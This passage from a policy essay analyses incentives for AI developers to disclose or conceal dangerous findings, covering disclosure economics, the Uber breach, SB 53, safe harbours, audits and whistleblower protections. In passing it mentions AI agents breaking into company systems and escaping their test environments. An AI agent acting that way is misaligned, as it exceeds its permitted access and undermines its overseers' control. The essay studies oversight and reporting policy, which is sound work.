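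The calculation leaves out an important benefit of monitoring, which is that the company can fix the model before anyone gets hurt. If these fixes saved the company more than $16.4 million a year, it would still choose to monitor. The incentive to monitor is weakest for dangers that would hurt outsiders without leaving evidence of which model helped cause the harm.

Other industries have avoided unwelcome facts. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. In that research, Juraku and Sugawara found that the industry's governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious safety problems persisted while companies followed formal procedures.

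Kierans and colleagues think companies have a good reason to document risks anyway. They cite interviews in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough records of good governance reduced nuclear operators' liability exposure and made insurance easier to obtain. That should encourage a company whose records show careful work, but it will not reassure one whose records show that managers ignored a danger staff had found.

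### When silence reveals bad news

Economic theory suggests that customers might solve the problem by treating silence as a bad sign. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately set out the argument in 1981. Suppose every developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 1 (least dangerous) to 5 (most dangerous), each level is equally common, and a developer can prove its level at no cost. If nobody published a result, customers would assume every model was at the average level, 3. Developers at levels 1 and 2 would therefore publish to show that their models were safer. The remaining models would now average 4, so developers at level 3 would publish too, and then those at level 4. Customers could then correctly assume that any developer still silent was at level 5.

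The argument fails if customers cannot tell whether a developer has tested its model. Suppose half of developers have no results. Those that tested and found level 4 or 5 can then stay silent and pass as untested. Customers estimate a silent developer's danger at about 3.4, since most silent developers have no results. A silent developer at level 5 therefore looks almost average.

Steven Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) also considers whether sellers choose to investigate their products in the first place. If disclosure is voluntary, sellers can announce good findings and conceal bad ones, which gives them more reason to investigate. Shavell found that they would then spend more on acquiring information than it was worth to society. Sellers have less reason to investigate if they must disclose whatever they find, but Shavell still favoured requiring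 them to disclose, because buyers' payments would then reflect the real value of the information and give sellers the right incentive to acquire it.

That conclusion may not hold for misuse. Someone buying a tutoring app might pay more for a model that its developer has tested thoroughly. But the price does not include the value of testing to a stranger whom one of the app's users might poison, because that stranger pays the developer nothing. A duty to report findings could therefore leave developers testing too little, unless the law also requires the tests.

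### Pressure to speak first

Silence becomes riskier once someone outside the company knows. In both the Hugging Face attack and the German wiki incident, outsiders went public before OpenAI did. With the figures above, a company that thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of exposure saves money on average by staying silent. If it then learns that the victim has logs of the attack and raises its estimate to 60 per cent, silence costs $120 million on average, against $50 million for a warning. Speaking first also lets the company explain events in its own words.

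Lawsuits over silence have the same effect by raising L. They may be one reason OpenAI now refers more users to the police. Too much pressure can also lead developers to over-report, as banks do in Takáts's model.

The case of Joseph Sullivan, then Uber's chief security officer, shows that concealment can have serious consequences. In November 2016, hackers told him they had copied data on about 57 million riders and drivers. Ten days earlier, he had testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating Uber's security after a previous breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A new chief executive disclosed the breach a year later.

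In 2018 Uber agreed to pay $148 million to settle claims by all 50 states and the District of Columbia. A federal jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Prosecutors agreed not to charge Uber itself, partly because its new leaders had disclosed the breach. Disclosure therefore helped the company, though it came only after a change of leadership.

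An AI developer that stays silent about a worrying test result is in a different position from Sullivan, who hid a crime from an agency that was already investigating. His own offense required active concealment, not just silence. A test result involves no crime by anyone. Even when an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, there may be no felony to conceal if no person intended the break-in. The closest parallel would be a manager who altered logs of escaped agents while a regulator was asking for them. For that manager, the risk of a personal conviction might matter more than any fine on the company.

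### Bigger fines or cheaper warnings

Large penalties work poorly when exposure is unlikely. If the chance of exposure is only 1 per cent, L would have to exceed $5 billion before a $50 million warning became cheaper than silence. Even the EU's maximum fine for this company would be well below that. Very large fines also give companies more reason to hide evidence.

Lawmakers can instead make warnings cheaper. Reducing W from $50 million to $20 million lowers the break-even to 10 per cent, as a $300 million fine would. Confidential filing is one way to reduce W, and SB 53 already provides for it. But the Act contains no safe harbour (a rule that shields a company from some liability if it reports in a set way). A plaintiff may still be able to obtain the company's copy of a report in a lawsuit.

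Confidentiality also keeps the information from deployers and victims who could use it. Officials should therefore be able to give them the facts they need, even if the report itself stays confidential.

A full safe harbour could protect a careless company from lawsuits by the people it hurt, whereas a narrower one would protect only the act of reporting. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, an American law of 2022, takes the narrower approach. Plaintiffs cannot use a company's report to the government, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence, but they can still seek logs and emails that exist independently of the report. A similar AI law would remove one reason to delay reporting while still allowing lawsuits over the underlying mistake.

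A bill in Congress, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would combine some of these ideas with a wider duty to report. Developers would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about dangerous activity, including capabilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the bill would protect sensitive information and let companies add details later. Allowing incomplete initial reports would address the excuse OpenAI gave in Australia.

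Kierans and colleagues suggest limiting liability for developers that meet certified safety standards. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps American nuclear operators' liability for an accident. A cap could persuade companies to accept closer inspection, but if a disaster caused more harm than the cap covered, victims or taxpayers would bear the rest.

### Making companies look

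A duty to monitor deals directly with the knowledge problem. In the example above, a company that has to spend the $10 million on monitoring can no longer save money by staying ignorant. The law could require developers to test for specified dangers, search for signs that agents have left their test environments, and keep logs long enough for someone to investigate.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents. But each company writes its own framework, so it can comply by promising modest checks and carrying them out.

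Monitoring users is harder to justify than monitoring models. A company can test its model for weapons advice without reading anyone's messages, but a duty to look for violent users would subject everyone to a search. A law could require developers to test their models and search their own agents' logs thoroughly, while leaving private conversations under stricter rules.

Outside auditors would make it harder for a developer to claim it knew nothing. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would have independent organisations review developers' safety. Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for such reviews, says the government would license the reviewers and could revoke a licence for inadequate work. Fathom also wants officials to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

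Auditors can miss what a developer doesn't show them. If the developer also chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor known for unwelcome findings may lose work to a more lenient competitor. Government licensing of auditors reduces this risk only if officials check some of the audits themselves. Officials could also assign auditors to companies, though each auditor would then need time to learn how an unfamiliar developer works.

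### Protecting employees who speak

Employees can raise the chance of exposure with fewer resources than a regulator can. Suppose 20 people in a company know about a danger, and each has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will reveal it is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18 per cent. If better protection raises each person's chance to 2 per cent, the combined chance rises to 33 per cent. That is above the 25 per cent at which staying silent no longer benefits the company, so the company has reason to give the warning itself.

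In 2024 contracts were the main obstacle to employees speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the employees also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they feared were not illegal.

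SB 53 has since addressed part of this complaint. It protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger that results from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent them from doing so. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but don't have to show that anyone broke the law. This partly fills the gap in reporting duties for dangerous capabilities, because a tester who tells the state about one can be protected even when the company has no duty to report it.

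Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, and share the reports with directors each quarter. This makes it harder for senior managers to say later that nobody told them.

California's general law protects other employees who report legal violations, including violations of SB 53. Contractors and outside evaluators have neither form of protection, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. That is a serious omission, since developers often use contractors to test their models. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed.

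LawAI identifies several other weaknesses:

- It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. The term might include everyone who works on information security, or only a small safety team.
- The danger must meet the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk, so a tester who expects 49 deaths has no protection under this part of the law.
- The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although an employee who sues can also win damages.

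SB 53 probably does not protect a chat reviewer who reports a fear that a user will shoot someone, because it does not cover such threats. A reviewer who calls the police after managers decide not to may have to rely on less certain protections elsewhere in California law. One argument for leaving that decision to the company is that a hundred reviewers with their own reporting thresholds could report many harmless users to the police. Reviewers could instead have the right to a quick second decision by someone outside the original chain of command.

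Senator Chuck Grassley's office argues in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourages people from approaching the government. His federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which went to a Senate committee in May 2025, would protect more people than California's SB 53. It would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 victims. An employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack might have qualified under the federal test but would have struggled to qualify under SB 53.

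Sources differ on whether the bill itself covers independent contractors. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says it does, while Sayidali and colleagues attribute that coverage to a version that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Legal 500 adds that the bill offers no financial reward for reporting, unlike the American programme for securities fraud. An employee who expects reporting to end their career in AI might therefore stay silent, even with a good chance of winning a retaliation lawsuit.

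Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November. The FRONTIER Act has not passed either. It would replace state laws on the most powerful models with federal rules, and one of its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By 1 December his Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Bills that have not become law when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
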